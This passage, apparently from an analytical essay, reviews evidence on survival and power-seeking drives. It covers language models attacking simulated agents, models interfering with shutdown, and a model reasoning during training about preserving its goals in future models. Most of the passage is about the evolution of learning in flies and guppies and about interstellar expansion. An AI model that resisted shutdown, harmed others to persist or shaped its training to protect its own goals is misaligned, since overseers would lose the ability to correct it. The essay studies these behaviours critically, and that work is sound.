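| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17 | 100 | 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 17 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 0 | 83 | 100 | 100 | 33 |
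| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 83 |

Masumori and Ikegami emphasise in their summary that compliance fell from 100% to 33% when the task became lethal. That happened with three of the eight models, while three others stayed at 100%. All the percentages are multiples of one-sixth, which is consistent with six trials per model in each condition. If so, the difference between 83% and 100% is a single trial, but three models each falling from six successes to two would be hard to attribute to chance.

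The evidence supports a weaker claim than Masumori and Ikegami's conclusion that the models have survival instincts, probably absorbed from human writing. Five of the eight models never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually gave energy away even though this could shorten its own life, but it also usually refused to enter the poison, so a single drive to survive doesn't describe it well.

The poison experiment has another difficulty. The three models that always obeyed progressed an average of 6.7 steps north, compared with 12.7 to 14 when the way was safe. This suggests that the poison usually killed them before they reached the treasure. If it did, entering the poison achieved nothing, and an agent that cared only about the treasure might also have stayed outside and looked for another route.

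The study also gives a reason not to rely on what models say they would do. Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether, if it were a superintelligent computer trying to cure cancer as fast as possible, it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. In the simulation, GPT-4o attacked its neighbour in 83% of the trials without food, and in one case it sent the victim an apology first. Killing a simulated agent is very different from harming people, so the two results don't contradict each other. But a good answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence about how a model will act when it controls something.

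All eight models date from 2024 and 2025 and are much less capable than the leading models of late 2026, so the percentages may not apply to newer systems.

### Shutdown and future versions

Tests of how language models react to being shut down have also given mixed results. Some models sometimes interfered with the shutdown, particularly when it would have stopped them from finishing a task, while others allowed it. The wording of the instructions made a large difference. These tests show that a model can resist shutdown without being asked to, but the resistance could have several causes.

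A model that tries to preserve its goals may not try to preserve itself, since it might accept being switched off if its successors had the same goals. In October 2026, the safety laboratory Apollo Research reported in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned, unprompted, about how its actions during training would affect future models. It seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developers wanted. Apollo warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals.

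This resembles what Omohundro predicted, because the model connected its present behaviour with its successors' goals. It also resembles much writing about AI that models may have read. A model could reason like this because it cares about the outcome or because it has learned how an AI in its position is supposed to reason.

### Three explanations and how to separate them

A language model might protect itself because it is pursuing a task and can't finish it if it stops running. This is the explanation Russell and Omohundro would expect. It fits shutdown tests in which the model interferes to complete its work, but not the simulation without food, where GPT-4o attacked even though the models had no task to complete.

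Imitation explains that result better. Stories about two starving strangers often end in violence, and a model that has learned from such stories may continue the scene in the same way. Telling GPT-4o that it was playing a game cut its attacks from 83% to 17%, as one would expect if the model was responding to the kind of situation described. But a model pursuing its own survival might also attack less if it believed that only a character in a game would die. Imitation of human text also can't fully explain the results, since all these models learned from broadly similar writing, yet some attacked, some shared and some did neither.

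The differences between models may come from their later training. Developers reward models for finishing long tasks, and a model that keeps running has more chances to earn rewards. Training could therefore strengthen habits that keep a model running, to the point where it protects itself even when this serves no task. A model with such a drive should behave the same way when the wording changes. In the simulation, only Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked equally often with and without the sentence about a game, which is too little evidence to establish a drive.

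The evidence so far favours the view that the behaviour in the simulation was imitation of people, and that later training determines which human patterns a model follows. Pursuit of the task better explains at least some resistance to shutdown. Neither set of results is good evidence of an independent drive to survive, though they don't rule one out.

An experiment could distinguish between the explanations by training four versions of the same model. Two would be trained on ordinary text, and two on text without passages about creatures or machines trying to stay alive. Researchers would then train one version in each pair on tasks where staying active increases reward, and the other on tasks where it makes no difference. Finally, they would give all four a harmless simulated task and a chance to avoid being switched off. In half of the trials, they would tell the model that another system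 was ready to finish the task equally well.

| Explanation | Which versions protect themselves when nobody else can finish the task | Which versions protect themselves when a replacement is ready |
|---|---|---|
| Pursuit of the task | All four | None |
| Imitation of human text | The two that read about survival | The same two |
| A drive produced by training | The two rewarded for staying active | The same two |

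The trials with a replacement are the most informative, because an agent that protects itself in them does nothing to help the task. The causes could also combine. For example, the only version to protect itself might be the one that had both read about survival and earned rewards for staying active, which would mean that the rewards strengthen a habit learned from the text.

The hardest part would be preparing the text. Nearly all human writing, from novels to safety manuals, reflects a desire to stay alive, and a model that had read none of this writing might understand too little about the world to recognise that someone was about to switch it off.

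## Whether evolution favours learning, intelligence and self-sufficiency

The arguments about survival and power begin with an agent that can already plan. In living things, selection had to produce that ability, and brains use a lot of energy. Kawecki, in *Evolutionary Ecology of Learning*, notes that the human brain makes up about 2% of an adult's weight but uses about 20% of the energy the body burns at rest. In infants the share can reach 50%. An animal that uses energy on its brain has less left for growth, eggs or fighting disease, so learning should spread only where it leaves the animal with more offspring overall.

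### When learning beats a fixed response

An animal can respond sensibly to its surroundings without learning. Many birds start courting when the days lengthen, because birds that did so in the past had chicks at the right time of year. But an animal that learns can find a good response within its own lifetime, even to something none of its ancestors met. For example, birds in laboratories quickly learn to peck at a geometric shape to get food.

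*On the Evolution of Learning* summarises a 1991 argument by the biologist David Stephens that evolution favours learning when conditions change between generations but stay regular within one. An inborn response is more efficient if conditions never change, and there is nothing to learn if they change completely unpredictably.

Suppose an insect eats ten meals in its life, each time choosing between two fruits, one nourishing and one worthless. An inflexible insect always eats the fruit it was born preferring. A learner picks its first meal at random and then always eats the nourishing fruit, but its larger brain uses as much energy as one good meal provides. The table shows the average number of good meals for each insect, after subtracting one for the learner's brain.

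| Which fruit is nourishing | Inflexible insect | Learner |
|---|---|---|
| Always the one the inflexible insect prefers | 10 | 8.5 |
| Either one, at random for each generation | 5 | 8.5 |
| Either one, at random for each meal | 5 | 4 |

The average in the second row overstates how well the inflexible insect does. Its line gets ten good meals in some generations and none in others, so it starves in the first bad generation. If the inborn preference were right in 85% of generations, the two averages would be equal, and learning would help only by preventing that starvation.

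The example also assumes that a wrong first bite does no harm. If the second fruit were deadly, half of the learners would die at their first meal. Real animals do die from inexperience, such as fledglings that are not yet good at finding food. Learning therefore has the greatest advantage where mistakes do little harm and the lesson stays useful for a long time.

### Breeding flies that learn faster

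Dunlap and Stephens (2009), in *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference*, complained that researchers knew a lot about how learning works but had little firm evidence about how it evolves. Experiments on fruit flies can provide such evidence because a generation takes as little as two weeks.

*Experimental Evolutionary Biology of Learning in Drosophila Melanogaster* (Mery, 2003) describes an experiment that closely matches Stephens's conditions. It began with descendants of 2,000 flies caught in Basel. In every generation, flies in eight selected populations could lay their eggs on orange jelly or pineapple jelly. One of the two contained bitter quinine for the first three hours, and neither contained it for the next six. Mery bred the next generation only from eggs laid in the last three hours on the jelly that had never been bitter.

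The bitter fruit alternated between generations. An inborn taste for orange would therefore help a fly's offspring in one generation and hurt them in the next, while a fly that remembered which fruit was bitter would do well in either. Eight control populations went through the same routine without quinine.

At the start, the bitter taste had no effect on where the flies laid their eggs later. From generation 15, the selected flies consistently laid more of their eggs on the correct jelly than the controls did. In generation 47, Mery gave flies lessons of different lengths. One 45-minute lesson changed the choices of the selected flies, whereas the controls needed 135 minutes to learn to avoid pineapple and 225 to learn to avoid orange. After 315 minutes, the controls did just as well, so selection had made the flies learn faster without raising the level they could eventually reach. It also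 improved their memory, since the controls lost most of the effect of a lesson within an hour, while the selected flies still showed it after three hours.

A stronger dislike of quinine or a sharper sense of smell does not seem to explain why the selected flies did better. Even in the first generation, flies laid fewer than 2% of their eggs on the bitter jelly, and this share did not change. Mery also found no improvement in the selected flies' ability to tell the fruits apart, and without a lesson they chose between the fruits much as the controls did.

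The improvement carried over to other tasks. The selected flies learned better than the controls when Mery replaced the jellies with apple and tomato. They were also better at learning which of two smells came before a violent shaking, and at remembering it a day later. Kawecki connects this result with people's skill at playing bridge and solving differential equations. These skills did nothing for our hunter-gatherer ancestors, so selection must have favoured them only indirectly, by favouring some other use of the same abilities. In Sober's terms, there was selection *of* them without selection *for* them. Understanding the universe, one of the activities on Hutter's list, could have arisen in the same way.

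Other insects have this potential too. In *Regulatory and sequence evolution in response to selection for improved associative learning*, parasitic wasps became better within ten generations at associating a colour with a place to lay eggs. But such experiments don't always work. Kawecki reports a failed attempt to breed flies that were better at avoiding a smell linked with shaking, and *Directional selection failed to produce changes in olfactory Y-maze learning and memory* (2025) reports that selection changed how the flies climbed instead of how well they learned or remembered.

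### What faster learning cost the flies

Flies selected for learning became better learners in 15 generations, but their larvae also became worse at competing for food. This may explain why the flies in Basel hadn't already evolved to learn better.

To measure this, Mery and Kawecki put a fixed number of eggs from one population into a vial with eggs from a white-eyed strain. They supplied so little food that fewer than half of the larvae survived. Control flies made up about 80% of the survivors in their vials, but flies from the learning populations made up only about 55% in theirs. That is 4 control flies or about 1.2 flies from the learning populations for every white-eyed survivor, so in a vial this crowded, learning would have to more than triple a fly's success in later life to make up for the loss. Crosses between the populations ruled out inbreeding as the cause.

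The fast learners also aged sooner. Their lives were shorter than the controls' by 15% for females and 10% for males. Kawecki doubts that this matters much in nature, where few flies live long enough to grow old. When young, the fast learners laid as many eggs as the controls, and their eggs survived equally well when food was plentiful.

Both trade-offs also appeared when selection ran in the opposite direction, so they are unlikely to be accidents in one set of populations. In *Learning Ability and Longevity*, Burger, Kolss and colleagues (2008) tested flies from populations that had evolved longer lives, and found that early in life they learned almost 40% less well than their controls. Flies that had evolved to grow up on very poor food also learned less well. Some of the genetic variants that improve learning seem to make flies age faster or compete less well as larvae. However, Kawecki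 reports no trade-off between learning and resistance to parasites.

Whether evolution favours faster learning in flies therefore depends on how much food the larvae have and how often the flies can use what they learn. A well-fed population in a changing environment might evolve to learn better, while a hungry population in a steady environment might evolve to learn worse.

### Bigger brains in guppies

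Flies that quickly learn which jelly to avoid are not necessarily more intelligent in general. Alexander Kotrschal, Niclas Kolm and others in Sweden studied a broader trait by breeding guppies, small tropical fish, for brain size.

The researchers started with three groups of 75 pairs of guppies. They could weigh a guppy's brain only after it died, so they let each pair breed first and then compared the parents' brain weight with their body length. In each group, they bred one line from the offspring of the 20% of pairs with the largest brains for their size, and another from the offspring of the 20% with the smallest. The lines' relative brain sizes differed by 9% after two generations and by 15.4% by the fifth generation, when the large-brained fish had 11.9% more neurons.

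*The benefit of evolving a larger brain* (Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues, 2013) describes a learning test for females from these lines. The researchers placed a card with two symbols at one end of a tank and a card with four at the other, and always put the food next to the same number. Then they took the food away and watched where each fish went first. Large-brained females did better, but they also had smaller guts and fewer offspring.

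The biologists Sue Healy and Candy Rowe doubted that this proved better learning. Small-brained fish might not have eaten during the training, and so had no chance to connect food with the cards. Kotrschal and his colleagues replied that the fish got no other food and ate every day. Healy and Rowe also suggested that large-brained fish might like looking at four symbols, but untrained fish from the same lines showed no clear preference. Large-brained fish might also have been hungrier. A separate test found no difference in appetite, but it included only 24 fish and could easily have missed a small difference.

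Other tests have given mixed results. *A larger brain confers a benefit in a spatial mate search learning* reports that large-brained males were better at learning their way through a maze to a female. *Brain size does not predict learning strategies in a serial reversal learning* tested the fish on a task in which the rewarded choice kept switching, and found that brain size did not predict how they approached it. A larger brain seems to help guppies with some kinds of learning, but these results don't establish that it helps with everything.

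In *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat*, Kotrschal, Buechel and colleagues (2015) tested whether a larger brain helps guppies survive. They built six artificial streams with shallow refuges and put 800 guppies in each. After the guppies had time to adjust, they added a pike cichlid, a fish that eats guppies. In *Large brains, short life*, Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and Kolm (2019) kept other guppies in separate tanks with plenty of food and no predators until they died naturally.

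| | Large-brained | Small-brained |
|---|---|---|
| Females alive after 13 weeks with a predator | 50.2% | 43.6% |
| Males alive after 13 weeks with a predator | 38.3% | 40.0% |
| Average lifespan without predators | 1,044 days | 1,274 days |

A larger brain helped females survive the predator but made no clear difference to males. The researchers suspect this is because large-brained males are also more colourful. Bright colours attract females but make a male easier for a predator to see, which may cancel out any advantage from being cleverer.

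In safe tanks, the large-brained fish had lifespans 18% shorter. Earlier tests had also found that they had weaker innate immune defences, and the researchers suggest that a larger brain leaves less energy for maintaining the body. Food was plentiful in both experiments, so neither measured how much the extra brain tissue would harm a hungry fish.

Even for females, fitness depends on the number of offspring as well as on surviving predators. Large-brained females were about 15% more likely to survive, but this advantage would disappear if they had 13% fewer offspring. The balance between survival and reproduction could also differ between species. Leslie Aiello, an anthropologist who had proposed that large brains evolve through a trade-off with gut size, was wary of extending the result beyond guppies and wanted to see similar research on mammals such as mice, according to National Geographic's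 *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains*.

### How learning can guide evolution

Animals' ability to learn changes how selection acts on their other traits. In the 1890s, the psychologist James Mark Baldwin and others suggested that learning could speed up the evolution of inborn behaviour. Animals in a new environment might survive at first by learning what to do, which would give selection time to produce offspring that do it without having to learn it. Parents would not need to pass on what they learned.

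Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan simulated a version of this idea in 1987. Each of their 1,000 simulated organisms had 20 switches and benefited only if all 20 were in the right position. Each switch had a gene that set it correctly, set it incorrectly or left the organism to find the right position by trial and error. At the start, about a quarter of the genes set their switch correctly, a quarter set it incorrectly and half left it to trial and error.

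If genes fixed every switch at random, only about one organism in a million would have all 20 right. An organism with 19 right would do no better than one with none, so selection could not build up the solution step by step. Learning makes this possible. In the simulation, each organism could make up to 1,000 random guesses at its open switches, and the sooner it succeeded, the more likely it was to become a parent. An organism that succeeded on its first guess had 20 times the fitness of one that never succeeded. These rules give the following averages.

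| Organism's switches | Average fitness |
|---|---|
| At least one fixed in the wrong position | 1.0 |
| 12 open, the rest right | 3.1 |
| 10 open, the rest right | 7.9 |
| 6 open, the rest right | 18.8 |
| 3 open, the rest right | 19.8 |
| None open, all right | 20.0 |

An organism born with ten switches set correctly and ten open to learning does better than one with eight correct and twelve open, so selection gradually replaces learned settings with inborn ones. But the benefit of fixing more switches shrinks as fewer remain open. An organism with three open switches finds the answer in about eight guesses, so fixing those switches would raise its fitness by less than 1%. In the simulation, the wrong settings disappeared while many switches remained open.

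The result depends on the unusual assumption that a partly correct solution is worthless. Mery notes that in later models with more general assumptions, learning speeds up evolution only under highly restricted conditions. Learning can also slow evolution down, because an animal that can learn the right behaviour gains little from being born with it.

In *The Effect of Learning on Experimental Evolution of Resource Preference*, Mery and Kawecki (2004) tested these ideas with the same two jellies, but this time the right choice never changed. They bred some populations only from eggs laid on orange and others only from eggs laid on pineapple. Half of the populations in each group were first trained with a bitter version of the wrong fruit, and the other half had to rely on their inborn preference.

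Both effects appeared. Flies that had lessons evolved a weaker inborn preference for orange than flies that had none when orange was the right choice, but a stronger one for pineapple when pineapple was the right choice.

Kawecki's explanation starts from the original flies' existing tendency to prefer orange. Suppose two flies would lay 55% and 65% of their eggs on orange without a lesson, and a lesson raises these figures to 78% and 82%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 4, so selection has less variation to act on. Suppose two other flies would lay 25% and 35% of their eggs on pineapple without a lesson. The first dislikes pineapple so much that it hardly ever tries it, so a lesson raises its figure only to 30%. The second is more willing to try it, and a lesson raises its figure to 50%. The gap doubles from 10 points to 20. Kawecki calls this explanation a hypothesis, but it agrees with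 a general condition that he and others derived in 2007, that learning speeds up evolution when it raises fitness proportionally more in individuals that are already genetically fitter.

Mery also reports that the ability to learn can evolve even when the right choice stays the same from generation to generation, which seems to contradict Stephens. This is probably because the flies' inborn preferences were still far from ideal, so a good memory helped until better ones evolved. Stephens's argument would then describe the conditions under which learning persists, since a population born with the right preference would no longer benefit from learning it.

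### Intelligence and number of children

No one can run a breeding experiment on humans. Hutter's claim that more intelligent people now have more power and money but fewer children is about correlations. He cites the psychologist Satoshi Kanazawa for the part about children but gives no figures, and the correlation may not exist.

Imagine that half of a population averages 110 on an intelligence test and the other half 90, and that couples in the first half have 1.8 children on average and couples in the second half 2.2. Weighting the parents by their number of children gives an average of

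$$\frac{1.8 \times 110 + 2.2 \times 90}{1.8 + 2.2} = 99$$

Selection has therefore lowered the average by one point. The children inherit only part of this change. If half of the variation in scores comes from genetic differences that parents pass on, the expected fall is half a point per generation. Better schools or nutrition could easily hide a change that small, so a rise or fall in test scores would not prove whether selection favours intelligence.

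Schooling makes the correlation between intelligence and small families harder to interpret. Suppose two women are equally intelligent, but one leaves school at 16 and the other finishes a doctorate at 30. If the second has fewer children, the reason may be the years she spent studying. Since intelligent people tend to study for longer, this effect alone could produce the correlation across a population. Selection would then act against whatever heritable traits keep people in education, which may include patience and ambition as well as intelligence. Comparing people with the same amount of schooling would help to separate the effect of intelligence from that of schooling.

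Researchers can give each person a genetic score for a trait by adding up many genetic variants, each with a weak statistical link to the trait. A score based on years of schooling includes variants that affect schooling in ways other than through intelligence, so it isn't a measure of intelligence. If people with high scores have fewer children, the variants that raise the score are becoming rarer, but this alone doesn't show which of their effects is responsible.

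The correlation could even have opposite signs for men and women, and an average over both sexes would not show the difference. In guppies, the effect of brain size on survival differed between males and females. In humans, money might make it easier for a man to find a partner and start a family, while earning it might leave a woman less time to have children.

Selection also depends on when people have children, as in Godfrey-Smith's example of fast and slow breeders. If every couple has three children, a family in which each generation has them at 20 will grow to about 3.4 times its original size in 60 years, while one in which each generation waits until 30 will grow to 2.25 times. In a growing population, selection could therefore work against intelligence if intelligent people had as many children as others but had them later.

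Hutter thinks that cultural evolution has largely replaced genetic evolution in humans. A childless engineer's invention can spread to millions of people, so being clever may help someone spread their ideas even if it doesn't help them pass on their genes. But the people who copy the invention need not be as intelligent as the engineer, and they may need less intelligence than before, since they no longer have to work out the solution themselves.

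### The cost of self-sufficiency

Humans can't make vitamin C, though most mammals can. Our distant ancestors ate enough fruit that losing the ability did them no obvious harm. Evolution can remove an ability in two ways. If the ability is useless but harmless, mutations may gradually break it because selection no longer removes them. If keeping it uses energy or other resources, individuals that lose it may have an advantage, and selection then favours dependence on an outside source.

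Bacteria are a simple example of the second process, because many of them leak useful substances that their neighbours can absorb. Suppose making a nutrient slows a bacterium's growth by 5%. A mutant that stops making it will outgrow the producers as long as they leak enough for everyone. But the mutants can't replace the producers completely, because the nutrient would then run out.

In a simple model, non-makers grow at full speed while makers form at least 20% of the population, and below that the non-makers' growth factor falls in proportion to the makers' share. When makers form 19% of the population, the non-makers' growth factor is 19/20, or 95%, of its full value, which equals the makers' own. Makers grow faster than non-makers below that share and slower above it. Selection therefore keeps some self-sufficient bacteria but favours dependence in most of the population.

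Biologists call this idea the Black Queen hypothesis, after the queen of spades in the card game Hearts, which one player has to take and each player tries to avoid. The argument works only for substances that leak, because a bacterium that kept all of its nutrient to itself would leave none for mutants to live on.

It also requires a reliable supply. If a current regularly carries single bacteria off to places where they have no neighbours, only those that can make their own nutrients will survive. Self-sufficiency, like learning, spreads where its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. *Maximum* self-sufficiency would benefit only an organism that could never rely on others for anything.

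Learning can make animals less self-sufficient. Kawecki notes that most songbirds learn their song from their father, and that some birds learn where to feed by watching other species. A bird that copies others avoids the harm of making its own mistakes, but it depends on having more experienced birds nearby.

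## Whether an intelligent civilisation would spread through space

A machine sent alone to another star would have to find its own energy and materials, repair itself and build any machines that travelled further. It would therefore combine four of the activities on Hutter's list: self-sufficiency, self-replication, spreading and transforming matter. Writers on extraterrestrial life have argued for decades about whether intelligent beings would launch such machines. Some think they would decide against it as dangerous or pointless. Others reply that what most civilisations decide hardly matters, because the few that expand will fill the galaxy.

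### Tipler's probes

In 1975, Michael Hart argued that if other civilisations had colonised the galaxy, they would be here. The physicist Frank Tipler strengthened the argument in 1980 by adding the self-copying machines that von Neumann had described. A probe would mine asteroids around another star, build copies of itself and send them onwards. Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026) quotes a passage in which Tipler points out that the original species would pay only for the first few probes.

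Even at 100 km a second, a probe would cover one light year in about 3,000 years and could cross the galaxy's 100,000 light years in about 300 million years. Tipler estimated that probes could fill the galaxy in the same time, and the galaxy is more than ten billion years old. Since no probes are here, he concluded that nobody had ever built them and that we are alone.

*Cosmological thinking* (2010) describes a 1983 reply by Carl Sagan and William Newman. They argued that unchecked doubling from a single probe could turn the entire mass of the galaxy into probes within two million years, and that any species intelligent enough to build one would realise this and refrain. The physicist Gregory Benford had made a similar objection in a letter printed in Physics Today's *Extraterrestrial intelligence* in 1982. He expected the probes to mutate and perhaps compete with their makers for raw materials,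 so he thought a wise society would keep them within about a thousand light years of home.

Tipler thought that engineers could prevent this by making any altered copy fail to work. Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, supports him by comparing probe replication to cell division. Sending a probe to every star takes about 100 billion replications. A human body goes through about 100,000 times as many cell divisions in a lifetime, and many people never get cancer. But the comparison assumes that probes would copy themselves at least as reliably as human cells, and nobody has built a probe that can copy itself. A runaway probe could also do far more harm than a tumour, which normally dies with the patient.

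Copying errors might stop the expansion instead. If each probe builds three copies and only a quarter of the copies work, each generation is three-quarters the size of the last and the line dies out. If half work, each generation is one and a half times as large as the last. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) states that, in general, expansion continues as long as probes replicate faster than they fail. Kowald, in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* (2016), doubts that anyone would want probes that reliable. Probes that travel at 1% of the speed of light and take 500 years to build each new probe would need 40,000 years to reach a star 200 light years away, and few societies may care about results that arrive so late.

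### Why one expanding lineage is enough

Even if Sagan and Newman are right about what nearly every civilisation would do, a single exception could still spread through the galaxy. The table gives the chance that at least one civilisation expands, assuming that each decides independently.

| Number of civilisations | Each has a 1% chance of expanding | Each has a 0.1% chance | Each has a 0.01% chance |
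|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If there were 100,000 civilisations and 9,999 in every 10,000 chose not to expand, about ten would still expand. For none to expand, something would have to make them all decide alike. Kipping (2026) notes in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* that the astronomer Jason Wright and others have called relying on such universal behaviour the "monocultural fallacy".

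Sagan and Newman based their reason for uniformity on selection. They thought that aggressive civilisations destroy themselves soon after inventing terrible weapons, so the ones that last long enough to colonise the galaxy are peaceful. The astronomer Michael Papagiannis argued similarly in 1984 that only civilisations that give up material growth survive its limits. But Wiley notes that probes can carry on after the civilisation that launched them has destroyed itself. Self-destruction therefore keeps the galaxy empty only if it always happens before a civilisation launches probes.

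Kipping applies Tipler's reasoning to the whole universe. In his model, self-spreading machines appear at random at a constant rate per galaxy. Each launch starts a sphere that grows at a fixed speed, and observers like us no longer arise inside it. The share of galaxies filled so far is

$$f = 1 - e^{-X}$$

where $X$ is the average number of launches, counting its own, that would have reached a given galaxy by now. Kipping lets launches begin 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, because the Earth took about that long to produce a technological species. At a tenth of the speed of light, half the universe is full today if about one galaxy in a million has ever launched anything. With ten times as many launches, the unfilled share falls from 1/2 to (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.1%. Near the speed of light, one galaxy in a billion is enough to fill half.

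### What the frontier selects for

Selection can also act among colonists once they are spreading. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson asks what they would be like after a very long time. He assumes that colonists differ in what they value, that each colony makes its own decisions and that nobody can enforce a claim to an empty star. The first colonists to land at a star therefore get it, so those at the frontier would be the ones that keep up the highest average speed.

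Suppose two lineages travel between stars ten light years apart at a tenth of the speed of light, so that each trip takes 100 years. The first stays at each star for 100 years before launching new ships, while the second stays for 900 years to build cities and write operas. The first therefore advances ten light years every 200 years, and the second takes 1,000 years to go as far. After 100,000 years, the first has spread 5,000 light years and the second at most 1,000. If the stars lie in a flat disc, the second has reached at most 4% of the area that the first has.

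Hanson calculates that a colony at the very edge of the expansion founds only one new colony on average, however many ships it launches. If two ships could be expected to succeed, a rival could pull ahead by launching sooner or aiming further and accepting the extra losses. Tough ships are therefore extremely valuable. When only one ordinary ship in a trillion survives the trip, a million ships that can penetrate twice as far are worth as much as a trillion ordinary ones.

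In this model, selection favours spreading but works against turning a star's planets into computers, another of Hutter's activities. The conversion might take thousands of years, and a colony that stayed to do it would fall behind. Hanson expects frontier colonists to use up whatever supports rapid growth and leave the rest, as a wildfire burns kindling but not thick trunks. Stragglers that keep their ancestors' values hurry after the frontier, so a wave of colonisation could pass through a region and leave most of its starlight and matter unused.

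Selection for speed might also matter less than Hanson's model suggests. The blog Reflective Disequilibrium (2012) compares two civilisations, one that wants to fill star systems with happy people and one that wants only to expand. If the first can expand at full speed and create its happy people afterwards, the second may have very little advantage. The same possibility weakened Hutter's argument that competition produces a desire for resources.

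Selection also has more opportunity to act when each trip is short. Colonists who moved ten light years at a time would need 100 million generations to cross a billion light years. *Space races* (Sandberg 2018) describes a plan Sandberg had published earlier with Stuart Armstrong, in which a civilisation sends probes directly from one solar system to every galaxy it can reach. Each probe then builds others to settle the stars around it. This takes very few generations, so the values of whoever launched first could survive largely unchanged.

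The colonists might also agree to restrain themselves. Hanson (2008), in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, writes that their behaviour will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial period. Genes, for comparison, cooperate inside a body but compete over larger areas. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) predicts that AI systems in charge of expansion would keep it slow and controlled, because they would see uncontrolled replication as a major risk. Such restraint could work for a single civilisation that agreed on rules before its first launch, but it would not stop a neighbour that had not agreed to them from expanding freely.

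### How much expansion would cost

Frank Drake, a pioneer of the search for alien radio signals, thought expansion through space would take so much energy that an intelligent civilisation would have a good reason to stay at home. He wrote in Physics Today that Tipler had mistaken the possible for the inevitable. Drake estimated that launching one probe of hundreds of tonnes at a tenth of the speed of light would take 10²² joules, or about a century of American energy production. He thought any sensible society would prefer to build cities on its oceans and turn its polar regions into gardens.

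Tipler answered that a probe travelling at 30 km a second would cost between $3 billion and $30 billion. A fast probe would cost about $100 trillion at the prices of the time, but he expected the cost to fall to $100 billion within 400 years if raw materials kept getting cheaper relative to wages. Both men were guessing about economies unlike any that has existed.

The physical minimum is easier to calculate. Armstrong and Sandberg concluded in 2013 that a small fraction of one solar system's resources would be enough to reach every accessible galaxy. Sandberg's later formulas show why. A probe has to carry fuel to stop at its destination, so its launch mass is larger than its payload:

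$$m = m_{\text{payload}}\; e^{\operatorname{artanh}(v/c)}, \qquad E = (\gamma - 1)\,mc^2, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}}$$

Here $v$ is the probe's speed, $c$ is the speed of light and $E$ is the energy needed to launch it. The first formula assumes a perfect rocket, which turns all its fuel into light. At 80% of the speed of light, the launch mass is three times the payload and $\gamma$ is 5/3. The table uses two payloads that Sandberg mentions and compares the energy for a billion launches with the Sun's total output.

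| Payload | Launch mass | Energy for one probe | Time the Sun takes to emit enough for a billion probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 grams | 90 grams | 5.4 × 10¹⁵ joules | 0.014 seconds |
| 500 tonnes | 1,500 tonnes | 9.0 × 10²² joules | 2.7 days |

Real probes would need much more energy. With a fusion rocket, the launch mass would be about 10,000 times the payload, and launching a billion of the heavier probes would take the energy in 25 years of sunlight. The civilisation would also have to collect that light, and dust would destroy some of the probes on the way. But the Sun will shine for billions of years, so energy alone is not a convincing reason not to spread. It is more doubtful that a small machine could land among unfamiliar rocks and build an industry.

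Resources help with almost any goal, so if expanding through space took little effort, it would make sense for many civilisations that don't value expansion for its own sake. But it would have to be worth more to them than anything else they could do with the same effort.

### Growing inward

A civilisation can gain computing power without travelling. Hutter distinguishes two kinds of intelligence explosion. An inward explosion turns a fixed amount of matter into an ever more efficient computer, while an outward one turns more and more matter into computers of fixed efficiency. He thinks outsiders would find an inward explosion interesting but an outward one threatening, since they could only flee until it caught up with them. He also observes that people have recently turned from exploring new places to exploring virtual worlds, which they can design as they like and reach more cheaply than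 the deep sea or space.

A civilisation has good physical reasons to stay compact. A message would take 100,000 years to cross a computer the size of the galaxy, so such a computer could hardly think as one mind. The minimum energy needed to erase one bit is proportional to temperature, so a civilisation could get 100 times as much computing from the same energy by cooling its machines from 300 degrees above absolute zero to three. It might therefore gain more by moving somewhere colder than by conquering warmer places.

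Expansion also brings diminishing returns. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) points out that colonisation cannot stay exponential, because every colonist takes up space. If a civilisation's frontier moves at a constant speed, its volume is proportional to $t^3$, where $t$ is the number of years since it began expanding, so its volume grows by a fraction $3/t$ each year. After 1,000 years it is growing by 0.3% a year, and after a million years by 0.0003%. An economy that kept growing by a few per cent a year would by then get most of its growth from better use of the matter it already had.

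Hutter expects inward growth to stop too, once all the available matter is computronium. If computronium is 10²⁰ times as efficient as present computers and efficiency doubles every 18 months, the civilisation would reach this limit in about 100 years. After that, it could get more computing power only by saving energy or finding more matter. A civilisation whose goals require a limited amount of thinking could stop there, but one that always wanted more would have to expand outwards.

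The case for staying compact shows that expansion can be a poor choice for many goals, at least for a long time. It explains an empty galaxy much less well, because it has the same problem as Sagan and Newman's argument. Even if a million civilisations stayed compact, one that chose to expand could still settle the stars between them.

### Grabby aliens

Hanson later combined the selection argument with an estimate of how often expanding civilisations appear. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), he and three colleagues define "grabby" civilisations as ones that expand at a common speed, visibly change the space they occupy and last until another such civilisation displaces them. Their model has three parameters:

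- **How often grabby civilisations appear.** The researchers treat humanity's date as typical of the dates when they start.
- **How fast they expand.** The researchers infer a high speed from the fact that we don't see any.
- **How strongly the chance of advanced life depends on time.** If life has to pass through $n$ very unlikely steps, its chance of reaching our level within a time $T$ is proportional to $T^n$.

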